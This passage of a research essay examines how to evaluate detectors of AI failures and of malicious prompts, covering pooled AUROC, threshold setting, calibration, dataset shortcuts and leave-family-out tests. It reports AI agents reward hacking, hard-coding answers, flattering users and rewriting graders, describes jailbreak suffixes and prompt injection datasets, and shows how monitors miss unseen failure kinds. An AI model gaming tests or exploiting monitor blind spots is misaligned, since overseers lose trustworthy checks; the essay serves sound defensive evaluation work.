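Zaro originally planned to use altered copies of known attacks as stand-ins for new ones, and added the withheld families only as a check. The alterations changed features that an attacker controls, such as packet sizes and timing, by up to about a factor of two. The detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the attacks even under the most effective alterations. These figures overestimated performance on the withheld families by 24 to 72 percentage points. A developer who paraphrases known hard-coding transcripts to imitate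 new failures could overestimate performance on new failures in the same way.

### What AUROC can hide

Pooling is the first danger. Suppose the developer scores 600 hard-coded answers, 300 cases of flattery and 100 rewritten graders against one set of clean outputs, and the separate AUROCs are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.50. The pooled AUROC is the average of the three, weighted by the number of failures:

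0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.935.

That looks like a good detector, although it does no better than chance on rewritten graders.

When the clean outputs also come from several sources, the pool contains comparisons across sources. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of biased labels in medical data, writes this out for two groups of patients. For any number of sources, the formula becomes

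pooled AUROC = Σ a_g · b_h · A(g, h), summed over all pairs of sources g and h,

where a_g is the share of failures that come from source g, b_h is the share of clean outputs that come from source h, and A(g, h) is the probability that a failure from g outscores a clean output from h. Only the terms with g = h compare outputs from the same source. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), which applies the same split to language models' attempts at reasoning problems, points out that a dataset with one attempt per problem has no same-problem pairs at all. The pooled figure then measures only whether a detector can rank problems.

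A detector can score well by recognising which tasks usually go wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examined predictors that read an agent's transcript and estimate whether the run will fail. Their AUROC was 0.732 to 0.752 when runs were pooled across tasks, but only 0.498 to 0.542, close to guessing, when runs of the same task were compared. Using information about the task and no transcript gave a pooled AUROC of 0.826.

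Pooling can also make a good detector look poor. Suppose clean outputs score 4, 8 and 12 in three tasks, and failures score 5, 9 and 13. The detector is perfect within each task, but a failure in the first task scores below the clean outputs in the other two, and the pooled AUROC is only 0.67 if the tasks are equally common. This example is adapted from Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* They also looked for the effect in real data by comparing 35 ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty on four question-answering tasks. In 66 of the 595 comparisons, one method beat another within every task but lost to it under some mixture of the tasks. Converting each method's scores to ranks within each task removed all 66 reversals, but it also discards any real information about which tasks are riskier.

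Quan and colleagues report both a pooled average and an average that counts each source equally. Qwen 3.5 Flash leads Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on the pooled average, 0.962 to 0.960, but trails it when each source counts equally, 0.943 to 0.951.

In a leave-family-out test, each fold trains a new detector with its own scale of scores. Pooling the scores from all folds can therefore bias AUROC, because it compares a failure scored by one detector with a clean output scored by another. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study of classifiers that read people's eye movements, measured this bias by shuffling the labels to remove any real signal. On every problem where the shuffle removed all the signal, AUROC calculated within each fold averaged 0.49 to 0.51, close to the chance level of 0.5. Pooled AUROC fell to 0.41 on one problem when the folds had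 unequal class balance. One possible cause is that withholding a fold with many positives leaves fewer in the training data, so the resulting model scores everything in that fold lower. The developer can avoid the problem by calculating AUROC within each fold and then averaging the results.

A detector can have a high AUROC on a withheld family and still miss most of its attacks at the chosen threshold. XGBoost's AUROC on withheld port scans was 0.949, yet it caught only 10% of them. An AUROC of 0.95 means that an attack scores higher than 95% of harmless flows on average, but a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate is higher than the scores of 99% of them. If every attack scored exactly at the 95th percentile of harmless traffic, the AUROC would be 0.95 and the recall would be zero. Averaged over the six families, the random forest and XGBoost had almost the same AUROC (0.963 and 0.966),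 but the random forest's recall was 76.2% and XGBoost's was 40.2%. Zaro recommends reporting recall at a fixed, realistic false-positive rate alongside AUROC, with the value for every seed.

### Setting the threshold

An operator has to choose a threshold before a new failure appears, so the threshold in the test must be chosen without looking at scores from the withheld family. Suppose a detector scores known failures near 0.9, rewritten graders (the withheld family) near 0.3, and almost all clean outputs below 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 separates the known failures from the clean outputs but misses every rewritten grader. A developer who sees the withheld scores will want to lower the threshold to 0.25, which would sharply increase recall, but an operator who had seen only the known failures would have had no reason to make that change.

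The main rule in the web-attack study sets the threshold from harmless examples only. Applied to the clean outputs here, with a false-positive rate of 1%, it might well give a threshold of 0.22. Zaro used the same rule, with 20,000 harmless flows set aside from the training data.

The rule works only if these clean outputs resemble the ones the detector will be used on. When Zaro trained on the earliest 70% of traffic and tested on the latest 30%, the three detectors in that comparison flagged 1.4% to 1.6% of harmless flows instead of the target 1%. A study should therefore report its measured false-positive rate alongside its target rate.

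Some researchers instead choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on known failures. F1 combines missed failures and false alarms in one number:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of failures caught, FP the number of clean outputs wrongly flagged, and FN the number of failures missed. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, did this for a detector of jailbreaks. Its targets are strings that an attacker's software adds to a harmful request to make a model comply, and it flags a prompt when the model's uncertainty about the next token stays unusually high. In each fold they withheld one method of generating the strings and set the threshold on the others. At one setting, the detector had an F1 between 0.81 and 0.86 on six models when all five methods appeared in both the training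 and test folds. With a method withheld, its average F1 was 0.51, while its AUROC was 0.90.

Much of this drop in F1 could come from a change in class balance rather than from a threshold failing on a new attack. The full benchmark has 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, while each single method supplies 100 to 312 attacks. A detector that always catches 85% of attacks and flags 20% of harmless prompts has an F1 of 0.83 with 1,012 of each, but 0.59 with 200 attacks and the same 1,012 harmless prompts. Recall and the false-positive rate don't change with class balance in this way, so they are safer for calculating a gap.

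A leave-source-out study of facial movements has the same problem. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) withheld each of five video datasets in turn and kept the threshold at 0.5. On the withheld dataset of people in pain, detection of raised cheeks had an AUROC of 0.837 but an F1 of 0.419. Raised cheeks occur in 11.5% of that dataset's frames and in about half the frames of one of the training datasets. The researchers conclude that the best threshold depends heavily on the dataset, but some of the difference between AUROC and F1 must come from the movement being less frequent in the pain dataset.

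### A floor and a ceiling

A recall or accuracy means little without knowing what was possible. If a reward model picks the better response in 72% of pairs from a withheld family, the model might have learned something general, or it might have scored almost as well before any training. The family might also be so hard that nothing could do much better. Clymer and colleagues deal with this by measuring three accuracies on the target, the data withheld from training:

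- S, after training on other data
- Z, from the untrained baseline
- T, after training on the target itself

Their baseline is the original language model, which simply chooses whichever response it finds more predictable. From these they calculate

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

Elicitation is meant to be the share of examples a model gets right out of those it is capable of getting right. Differential elicitation is the part of that share that comes from the training. Suppose a reward model scores Z = 0.60 before training and S = 0.72 after it, and is capable of T = 0.90. Elicitation is then 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80, and differential elicitation is (0.72 − 0.60) / 0.90 = 0.13. The elicitation score suggests that the model carries most of its ability over to the new family, but the differential score shows that it already had most of that ability before training.

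Guessing gets half of the pairs right, so in this example random guessing would give an elicitation of 0.56 rather than 0. Differential elicitation is negative if training makes the model worse, and it can't exceed (T − Z) / T, which is 0.33 here. Clymer and colleagues therefore report the maximum beside each result, as in 12% of a possible 48% for their best method. The share of the available improvement is (S − Z) / (T − Z), which is 0.40 in the example.

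T is an imperfect ceiling. Training on the target can teach a model new facts or skills, which pushes T too high, since the aim is to find out what the model could already do. Clymer and colleagues limit the target training to 650 examples to reduce this effect. The target data may also contain a shortcut. In their sycophancy datasets, particular prompts go with particular answers, so a model can reach a high T by learning the prompts. They replace such datasets with cleaned versions when they measure T. T also depends on which training methods the researchers try. They took the best of seven, so an eighth could raise T and lower every method's elicitation. Even an accurate T would not establish that the model has a general concept of following instructions, since a model can learn to do well on one narrow dataset without that concept.

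The same idea works for detectors, with T as the recall on a family when the training data includes other examples of it (the family's random-split score). ModernBERT's recall is 55.4% on withheld path traversal attacks and 99.8% on known ones, which gives an elicitation of 0.56. The lowest floor is the false-positive rate, because a detector that flags 1% of flows at random also catches 1% of attacks.

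A more demanding baseline is a method that has never seen a failure. Zaro trained two such methods on harmless traffic alone and had them flag whatever looked most unusual. On average they caught 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks, far fewer than the detectors trained on other families caught. But the better of the two, an isolation forest, caught 61.0% of port scans, more than XGBoost (9.7%) or the random forest (48.1%), which had both been trained on the five other kinds of attack.

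### How much a few families can show

A score on a withheld family varies by chance with the test examples, the training run, and the choice of families. Researchers can measure the variation from the first two by collecting more data and repeating the training. The choice of families usually causes the most variation, and neither method reduces it.

In the invented example, the four recalls of 90%, 80%, 40% and 10% have a standard deviation of 37 points. The usual 95% interval for the mean over all families of this sort, including ones nobody has tested, is

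mean ± t × s / √K = 55 ± 3.18 × 37 / √4 = 55 ± 59,

where s is the standard deviation and 3.18 is the value of t for four observations. The interval runs from −4% to 114%. Recall can't be below 0 or above 100%, so the four folds have excluded no possible value of the mean. The prediction for a single fifth family is vaguer still, at 55 ± 132, because its own score will vary around the mean.

Testing more examples from the same four families would hardly narrow the interval for the mean, because with 300 failures in each family, the sampling error of each recall is already at most about 6 points. The developer would need about 55 families to narrow the interval to ±10 points, assuming the same spread between families.

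Scores on four families are weak evidence about the score on a fifth. If all five families come from the same population, each is equally likely to be the hardest, so the score on the untested family has a one in five chance of being lower than the other four, whatever the shape of the distribution.

These calculations assume that families are independent draws from one population of failures, which is doubtful. Researchers test only families that somebody has already noticed. The families also overlap, as the two kinds of flooding attack do, so a detector's success on one depends on which others remain in the training data. The folds share most of their training data too, and *Model validation in machine learning* warns against treating them as independent replicates for that reason. If a policy under training produces the next failure, the policy may have found it because the detector performs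 poorly on it. The interval is best read as a warning about how few families were tested, and the real uncertainty about a new failure could be greater.

The same family name may cover different attacks in different datasets. Zaro repeated the experiment on a second collection of traffic with the same six labels. XGBoost caught 4% of withheld brute-force attacks in the first collection and all of them in the second. Its recall on botnets rose from 21% to almost 100%. The general result held, with gaps of 16 to 68 points between performance on altered and withheld attacks, but a recall figure for "brute force" evidently applies only to one dataset and one set of training families.

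The training run can matter almost as much. With botnets withheld, the FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of them under one random seed and 0.0% under each of the other four. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of withheld port scans in two runs and 23% to 26% in the other three. Whether a detector recognised the new attack depended largely on which flows were sampled for its training set. A single run could therefore have suggested either that the detector catches most of the new attacks or that it misses most of them, and the FT-Transformer's average of 17.6% matches none of its five runs. Each botnet test had only 221 flows, and Zaro draws no conclusion about that family, but the port scan tests had over 2,000.

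Repeating the training measures only how stable the result is for the families tested. XGBoost's recall on altered attacks was 59.5 points higher than its mean recall on withheld families, with a 95% interval of ±6.7 points across seeds. Treating the six withheld families as a random sample gives a mean recall of 40%, with an interval of ±48 points. A reader who saw only the first interval would think the result much more general than it is.

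Counting every run as a separate observation can overstate the evidence, because runs of the same detector with different seeds are not independent. Zaro tested whether the detectors that coped best with altered attacks also did best on withheld families. Four detectors with five seeds each give twenty points, and a test that treats these as independent gives p < 0.001. A test on the four detectors' averages gives p = 0.21.

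R_random varies as well. In a study of facial movements, Hinduja and colleagues changed only which people went into which of three folds, and the 95% margin on the F1 for a single movement averaged ±0.065. The F1 scores of 17 published methods on that dataset span 0.041, though the comparison is a little unfair because the published scores are averages over many movements and should vary less than the score for one. AUROC was steadier, with a margin of ±0.034.

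### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequency of failures, so about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 should be failures. Operators need calibration if they want to treat a score as the probability of failure, such as when they decide which transcripts are worth a human review.

A withheld family can ruin a detector's calibration overall while barely affecting its calibration on the known families. Suppose a detector assigns each of 100 outputs a 0.05 probability of being a failure. If it is calibrated, about five of them are failures. But if 30 of the 100 are rewritten graders that the detector misses, the true share is at least 30%. Adjusting the probabilities on known failures beforehand wouldn't have corrected this, and adjusting them on the withheld family would invalidate the test. Clymer and colleagues follow the same rule for reward models. They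 use only the source data to fit the function that turns some of their scores into probabilities.

To measure the error, they sort predictions into five equal ranges of probability and compare the average prediction in each range with the share that turned out correct:

RMS calibration error = √[ (1/5) × Σ (average probability in range i − share correct in range i)² ].

If the average probabilities are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and the true shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the differences are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the error is 0.17. Every range counts equally, however few examples it contains, so a handful of unusual predictions can change the error a lot.

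A detector can have a low calibration error and still be useless. In Clymer and colleagues' comparison, random guessing had the lowest calibration error, 0.01, because guessing with 50% confidence every time is right half the time. Calibration also depends on how common failures are. If half the test outputs are failures, a 90% probability of failure means odds of 9 to 1. If failures make up 1% of outputs in use and nothing else changes, the same evidence gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of about 8%. A threshold set by the false-positive rate uses only the order of the scores, so it works whether or not the probabilities are calibrated.

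### Choosing a method without using the withheld family

If a developer chooses the version of a detector that scores highest on the withheld family, that score will on average overstate the detector's performance. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions, and chance moves each one's score by a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest-scoring version will on average appear about 9 points better than it is. Averaging each version's score over four withheld families with independent errors would halve this, to a little under 5 points.

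Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call selection on the test domain an "oracle" method and limit it to 20 looks, one for each combination of settings, with no choice of checkpoint. They note that the results can be too high, because selection uses the test domain, or too low, because the limit leaves many settings untried. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the difference between the results of oracle and ordinary selection to estimate how much information about the test domain may leak. On two image collections, testing each trained model on more domains reduced the difference, because one choice of settings is unlikely to suit several domains by luck.

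Using the test environment to select models can account for most of a reported improvement. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label during training but is misleading in the test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), citing Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, reports that most of the improvement from specialised methods on this benchmark disappears when researchers stop selecting models this way.

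An alternative is to select on known families. This keeps the withheld family out of selection, but it may favour a detector that has specialised in the known ones. A compromise is to select on a separate family, used for neither training nor testing. The developer might train on hard-coding and false test reports, choose among versions by their recall on flattery, and test once on rewritten graders. Both the clinical study and *OoD-Bench* (2021), a comparison of methods for handling shifts in data, include a selection set that matches neither the training data nor the test data. The method assumes that a detector that does well on flattery will also do well on rewritten graders, which could easily be false because the families are so different.

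Rotating the selection family avoids relying on one choice but requires many more training runs. With four families, each test family leaves three candidates for selection, so each version needs 12 training runs. Twenty versions and five seeds bring the total to 1,200. Each run also trains on only two families instead of three. *OoD-Bench* gives both the added computation and the loss of training data as reasons for using a fixed selection set.

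Choosing settings by their test results can favour either side of a comparison. For their baseline, which looks for stretches of improbable text, Alshaalan and Rodrigues picked the best of five window lengths separately for each withheld attack and each measure. This inflates the baseline's score, since nobody could choose the window that way in advance. Their table of results on withheld attacks shows their own detector at a high-sensitivity setting, which had already given it the best F1 on the full benchmark, which includes every attack. At that setting it beat the baseline on withheld attacks by 0.02 to 0.03 in F1, but at the standard setting, which they use for their main results, it lost by 0.01 to 0.02.

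## Why random splits give higher scores

A random split can give a much higher score than a withheld dataset even when the developer chooses the threshold and settings correctly. Suppose every hard-coding transcript comes from a public benchmark that prints a task number, while every clean transcript comes from a company's own logs, which have no such number. A detector can label all of them correctly by looking for the number. This works equally well on a random test set, which contains transcripts from both sources. But the detector would miss a transcript from the company's logs in which the AI rewrote the grader, because that transcript has no task number.

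A task number is easy to find and delete, but datasets also differ in their prompt templates, in the length and vocabulary of their texts, and in what their labellers counted as a failure. Labelling habits can even conflict. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) combined 16 public benchmarks for a commercial detector of attacks on language models, and screened for near-identical prompts with opposite labels in different datasets. A classifier can get both labels right only by picking up small differences between the prompts that reveal which dataset each came from.

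### How much the source gives away

Suppose a detector ignores the content of every output and gives one high score to everything from dataset A and one low score to everything from dataset B. Let a be the share of all failures that come from A, and b the share of all clean outputs that come from A. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = (1 + a − b) / 2.

If A supplies 90% of the failures and 10% of the clean outputs, then a = 0.9, b = 0.1, and the AUROC is 0.90. If A contains only failures and B only clean outputs, then a = 1, b = 0, and the AUROC is 1. If both datasets have the same failure rate, a equals b and the AUROC is 0.5.

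*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) combined chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A neural network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. On images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. Another network correctly identified which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

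Confounding is extreme when all the positives come from one dataset and all the negatives from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a study of detectors trained on data combined this way, calls this "near worst-case confounding". Collections of attacks on language models often have the same structure, because one team gathers attacks and another gathers ordinary requests.

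### Malicious prompts with whole datasets withheld

Fomin measured the effect on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to extract a secret password. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 to withhold one at a time. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both.

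The templates are often obvious. Every prompt in Mosscap, the password dataset, gives the model the same instructions to guard the word "LIGHTHOUSE", and every prompt is malicious. A probe that detects those instructions can label all of Mosscap correctly without using anything the attacker wrote.

Fomin trained logistic regression probes on the activations of four language models and compared five random folds with withheld datasets.

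| Language model | AUROC, random folds | AUROC, datasets withheld | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two scores in the last row differ by 16.9 points, which is more than rounding can explain, but the discrepancy is too small to matter here.) A conventional test set would not have revealed the problem, because the Llama probe's AUROC was 0.997 on the official test splits that six of the datasets provide.

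The gap also varies across these six datasets. The next table compares the Llama probe's accuracy on each one with and without training on other examples from the same source.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Source in training | Source withheld | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
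| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

Enron consists of ordinary business emails, so the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of them in the first case and 17.4% in the second. For each dataset, the two accuracies come from different samples, and Deepset's official test split has only 116 prompts, so the smallest gaps mean little.

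Across the 17 datasets, accuracy on the withheld dataset ranged from 42.8% for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% for Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. Accuracy also depended on the language model. When InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs, was withheld, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

Part of the headline gap may come from how Fomin calculated AUROC. Eleven of the 17 folds contain only one class, so they have no AUROC individually. Fomin therefore pooled the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) report that, with datasets withheld, one of their probes had an AUROC of 0.844 when they averaged over the datasets that contain both classes, but 0.747 when they pooled the scores for those same datasets. The table of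 accuracies doesn't depend on pooling, but a shift in scale affects it too, because Fomin kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout.

### Features that depend on one dataset

Fomin then tested whether a classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from using the model's activations. A classifier trained on the raw activations, which the probes in the tables also used, was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. A classifier trained on the output of a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, was right 96.6% of the time.

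That shows only that a probe *could* use the source. To find features whose usefulness depends on a particular dataset, Fomin trained a probe on the autoencoder features and compared its weights with and without each dataset. The retention of feature j is

r_j = min_i [ w_j^(−i) / w_j ],

where w_j is the feature's weight when the probe trains on everything, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is withheld. The minimum picks out the dataset whose removal hurts the feature most.

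For example, every prompt in LLMail, a set of malicious emails, has a subject line followed by a body. Suppose a feature responds to that layout and has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. Its weight is 2.1 without Mosscap, 1.9 without InjecAgent and 0.2 without LLMail. The lowest ratio is 0.2 / 2.0, so the retention is 0.1, and nearly all of the feature's weight came from LLMail. A feature that responds to "ignore your previous instructions" might also have a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, but weights of 1.8, 1.9 and 1.6 in the same three cases, for a retention of 0.8. A negative ratio means that the feature switched from being evidence of an attack to being evidence against one, or the reverse.

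Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 on Gemma (44%). These shares depend heavily on the cut-off, and the Llama figure is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so someone who looked only at firing rates would have mistaken them for real signs of an attack. One of them kept 3% of its weight when Fomin withheld Jayavibhav.

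Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. In Quan and colleagues' data, all the examples of reward tampering come from Countdown-Code, so a feature that responded to reward tampering would lose most of its weight without that dataset, even though it describes the failure itself. High retention doesn't prove that a feature is sound either. If the same model had written the attacks in every dataset, its style would predict the label whichever dataset was left out. The COVID-19 study shows a similar problem with external test sets, which can contain the same shortcuts as the training data.

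### Seven remedies that did not work

Fomin tried seven existing methods to stop a model from relying on the source of its data, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Remedy | How it works | Change in accuracy on withheld datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Trains the representation so that a second classifier cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
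| Inverse-size weighting | Weights each example by 1/n, where n is the size of its dataset | −1.0 |
| Inverse-root weighting | Weights each example by 1/√n | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Balances the kinds of attack instead of the datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign examples, within datasets or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Shortcut removal (Gemma) | Sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

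The averages hide some large effects on individual datasets. Subspace projection raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Deleting random sets of 16 directions changed the average by only 0.02 points, so the 16 directions that identify the dataset must also help to identify attacks. As further evidence of this overlap, Fomin found that about 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector lay in those 16 directions, compared with 0.4% for random ones.

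The list is only limited evidence against these methods. Fomin tuned them only moderately and does not rule out that domain-adversarial training could work with better settings. The probes already used class balancing by default, so trying it again tested little that was new. Reweighting also cannot break the link between source and label in a dataset that has only one label. If every Mosscap prompt is malicious, there are no benign Mosscap prompts to give more weight to.

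Adding more sources is not a reliable fix either. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, trained chest X-ray classifiers on data from one hospital or from two combined. In 43% of the settings they tried, adding the second hospital lowered accuracy on the group of patients the classifier did worst on, because it introduced a correlation between hospital and disease. Balancing the data sometimes helped.

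### Withheld datasets and withheld kinds of attack

Fomin also withheld four whole categories: harmful requests, jailbreaks, indirect injections and all the purely benign datasets. This is closer to a leave-family-out test. Overall accuracy was 2.6 points lower than when withholding one dataset at a time, and pooled AUROC was 2.8 points lower.

| Category | One dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
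|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Among the attacks, almost all of the extra loss came from harmful requests. That category consists of two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, which have very similar activations. Withholding only AdvBench leaves HarmBench in the training data, which is the problem with narrow families described earlier.

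The small drop for jailbreaks may be due more to how the datasets were labelled than to generalisation. Fomin assigned each dataset as a whole to a category, and the jailbreak category contains two datasets. Jayavibhav and Qualifire are classed as mixed but also include jailbreaks. Unless Fomin removed those examples too, the probe was still trained on jailbreaks before being tested on them.

Accuracy on LLMail, one of the three indirect injection datasets, rose by 9.9 points when the other two, BIPIA and InjecAgent, were also left out of training. Fomin suggests that the probe had been learning something misleading about LLMail from them. Accuracy also varied more between datasets in the same category than between categories. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, though both are lists of harmful requests. These results suggest that the source of an attack can matter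 as much as its kind, so a test of new failure families has to control for both.

### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

One way to test whether shortcuts cause the gap is to remove them and see whether it closes. When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcut features on Llama, the average AUROC on withheld mixed datasets went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin's explanation is that other features carry the same information, and the paper explicitly does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. But the result doesn't rule that out. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, so others can easily replace the 14 that were deleted. The experiment also reports only the score on withheld datasets, while removing shortcuts that inflate the random-split score should mainly lower the random-split score.

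A better reason to doubt that recognising the dataset explains everything is that half of Jayavibhav's prompts are malicious, so knowing that a prompt comes from Jayavibhav doesn't help predict its label. Yet Jayavibhav has the table's largest gap between random folds and withheld datasets, at 25.4 points. The gap averages 12.5 points across the five other mixed datasets, excluding BIPIA, which is 95% malicious. These gaps could come from patterns specific to one dataset, such as a template used in Jayavibhav only for attacks, or from labelling rules that other datasets don't share. They could also arise because a withheld dataset contains attacks unlike any in the training data. In that case, the probe scores higher on random splits because it has relevant examples to learn from, not because it uses a shortcut. Fomin's experiments can't separate these explanations.

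Experiments that change the link between source and label are more informative. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one set the rate was 5% at both hospitals, and in others it was 9% at one and 1% at the other. Making the rates unequal raised the network's score on new patients from the same two hospitals, but not in Indiana. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. Since only the prevalence at each hospital had changed, this is good evidence that a source shortcut can inflate an internal score, at least for X-rays.

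In a comparable experiment on text, Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) trained probes to separate one malicious dataset from one benign dataset. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. A Llama-3.1-8B probe that had caught 99.5% of the original AdvBench prompts also flagged 79% of the harmless versions. After GPT-4o reworded those versions to change their structure, the probe flagged only 4%. The probe had evidently learned how AdvBench requests are phrased much better than what makes them harmful. The same language model, when asked directly whether prompts were safe, was right at least 99.5% of the time on the four datasets tested, so it could judge harmfulness even though the probe did not.

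The rewording may have changed more than the template, and a probe trained on only two datasets is less likely than most to learn anything deeper than the template. Still, the experiment shows that the mechanism operates in the kind of probe Fomin studied.

If the gap arises because the source predicts the label, it should shrink when both classes come from the same source. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) built its data this way, inserting attacks into half of the documents in each of five collections, including Enron emails and Wikipedia, so that the collection did not predict the label. With every document cut to 100 words, a detector whose threshold was set on Enron had an AUROC of at least 0.9996 on the other collections. *AlignSentinel* (2026) likewise reports strong detection after withholding four of the eight topic areas in a single benchmark. Each paper built its attacks in the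 same way throughout, so these tests show that a detector can handle a new source, but they don't show whether it can handle a new kind of attack.

### Independent evidence

Fomin wrote the workshop paper alone and works for Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. The closest thing to a replication is by David and colleagues, a Zenity team that includes Fomin. They used 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets, with activations from Llama-3.1-8B only. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on random folds. When datasets were withheld, five types of probe had average AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.92 on the seven datasets that contain both classes. All five flagged at least 97% of one withheld collection of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools. One possible reason is that AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which supply many of the tool-using examples in training, are almost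 entirely malicious.

Support from outside the company is less direct. Wang and colleagues, at three universities, found much larger losses than Fomin did. With BeaverTails as its malicious training dataset, the Llama probe above was 99.5% accurate on a random split but caught only 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) describes a detector that had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data from its own sources but misclassified about a third of a benign set from elsewhere. That set contained only security-related text, which makes it harder to classify than ordinary traffic. Goehausen and Sousa withheld each of their 16 benchmarks in turn. Their detector did far worse than average on one built around role-play, but they don't report a gap comparable to Fomin's. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites the finding that standard splits inflate AUROC but doesn't retest it.

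All of these studies concern inputs to a language model, whereas a failure detector judges what the model does. This affects how large a gap to expect because the datasets are put together differently. Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets have only one label. Several reward hacking collections, like MALT, contain both failures and clean outputs for similar tasks, so knowing which dataset an example came from helps much less in predicting its label.

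## What held-out tests show for failure detectors

Quan and colleagues ran leave-source-out tests on detectors that judge what a model did. They used 5,021 outputs from six collections of reward hacking, and about half of the outputs are failures.

| Dataset | Outputs | Contents | Written by | Labels checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School of Reward Hacks | 2,046 | Short tasks whose prompts state a measure that can be gamed | GPT-4o | A language model |
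| Jozdien | 1,605 | Coding problems and literary questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | Nobody |
| TRACE | 517 | Coding agents with simulated tools | Claude Opus 4.5 | People |
| MALT | 419 | Agents on software and research tasks | Various models | People |
| Countdown-Code | 334 | An arithmetic game with an editable test file | o4-mini | A fixed rule |
| Matonski | 100 | Computing tasks with the expected answers in a readable file | GPT-OSS-20B | A language model |

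The hacks in School of Reward Hacks, Jozdien, TRACE and Matonski were deliberately elicited, and those four datasets supply 85% of the outputs. Only Countdown-Code and part of MALT contain hacks that a model produced unprompted.

### Detectors without extra training

The researchers first asked six general-purpose models to estimate the probability of reward hacking in each transcript. The instructions mentioned gaming an evaluation, tampering with tests or rewards, sycophancy, and exploiting the tools or sandbox. So unlike the detector in Kezendirane's study, these models had a description of most of the failures they were looking for.

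| Detector | Pooled AUROC | Mean AUROC per dataset | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (no MALT) | 0.960 | 0.938 | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 76.2% | 88.3% |
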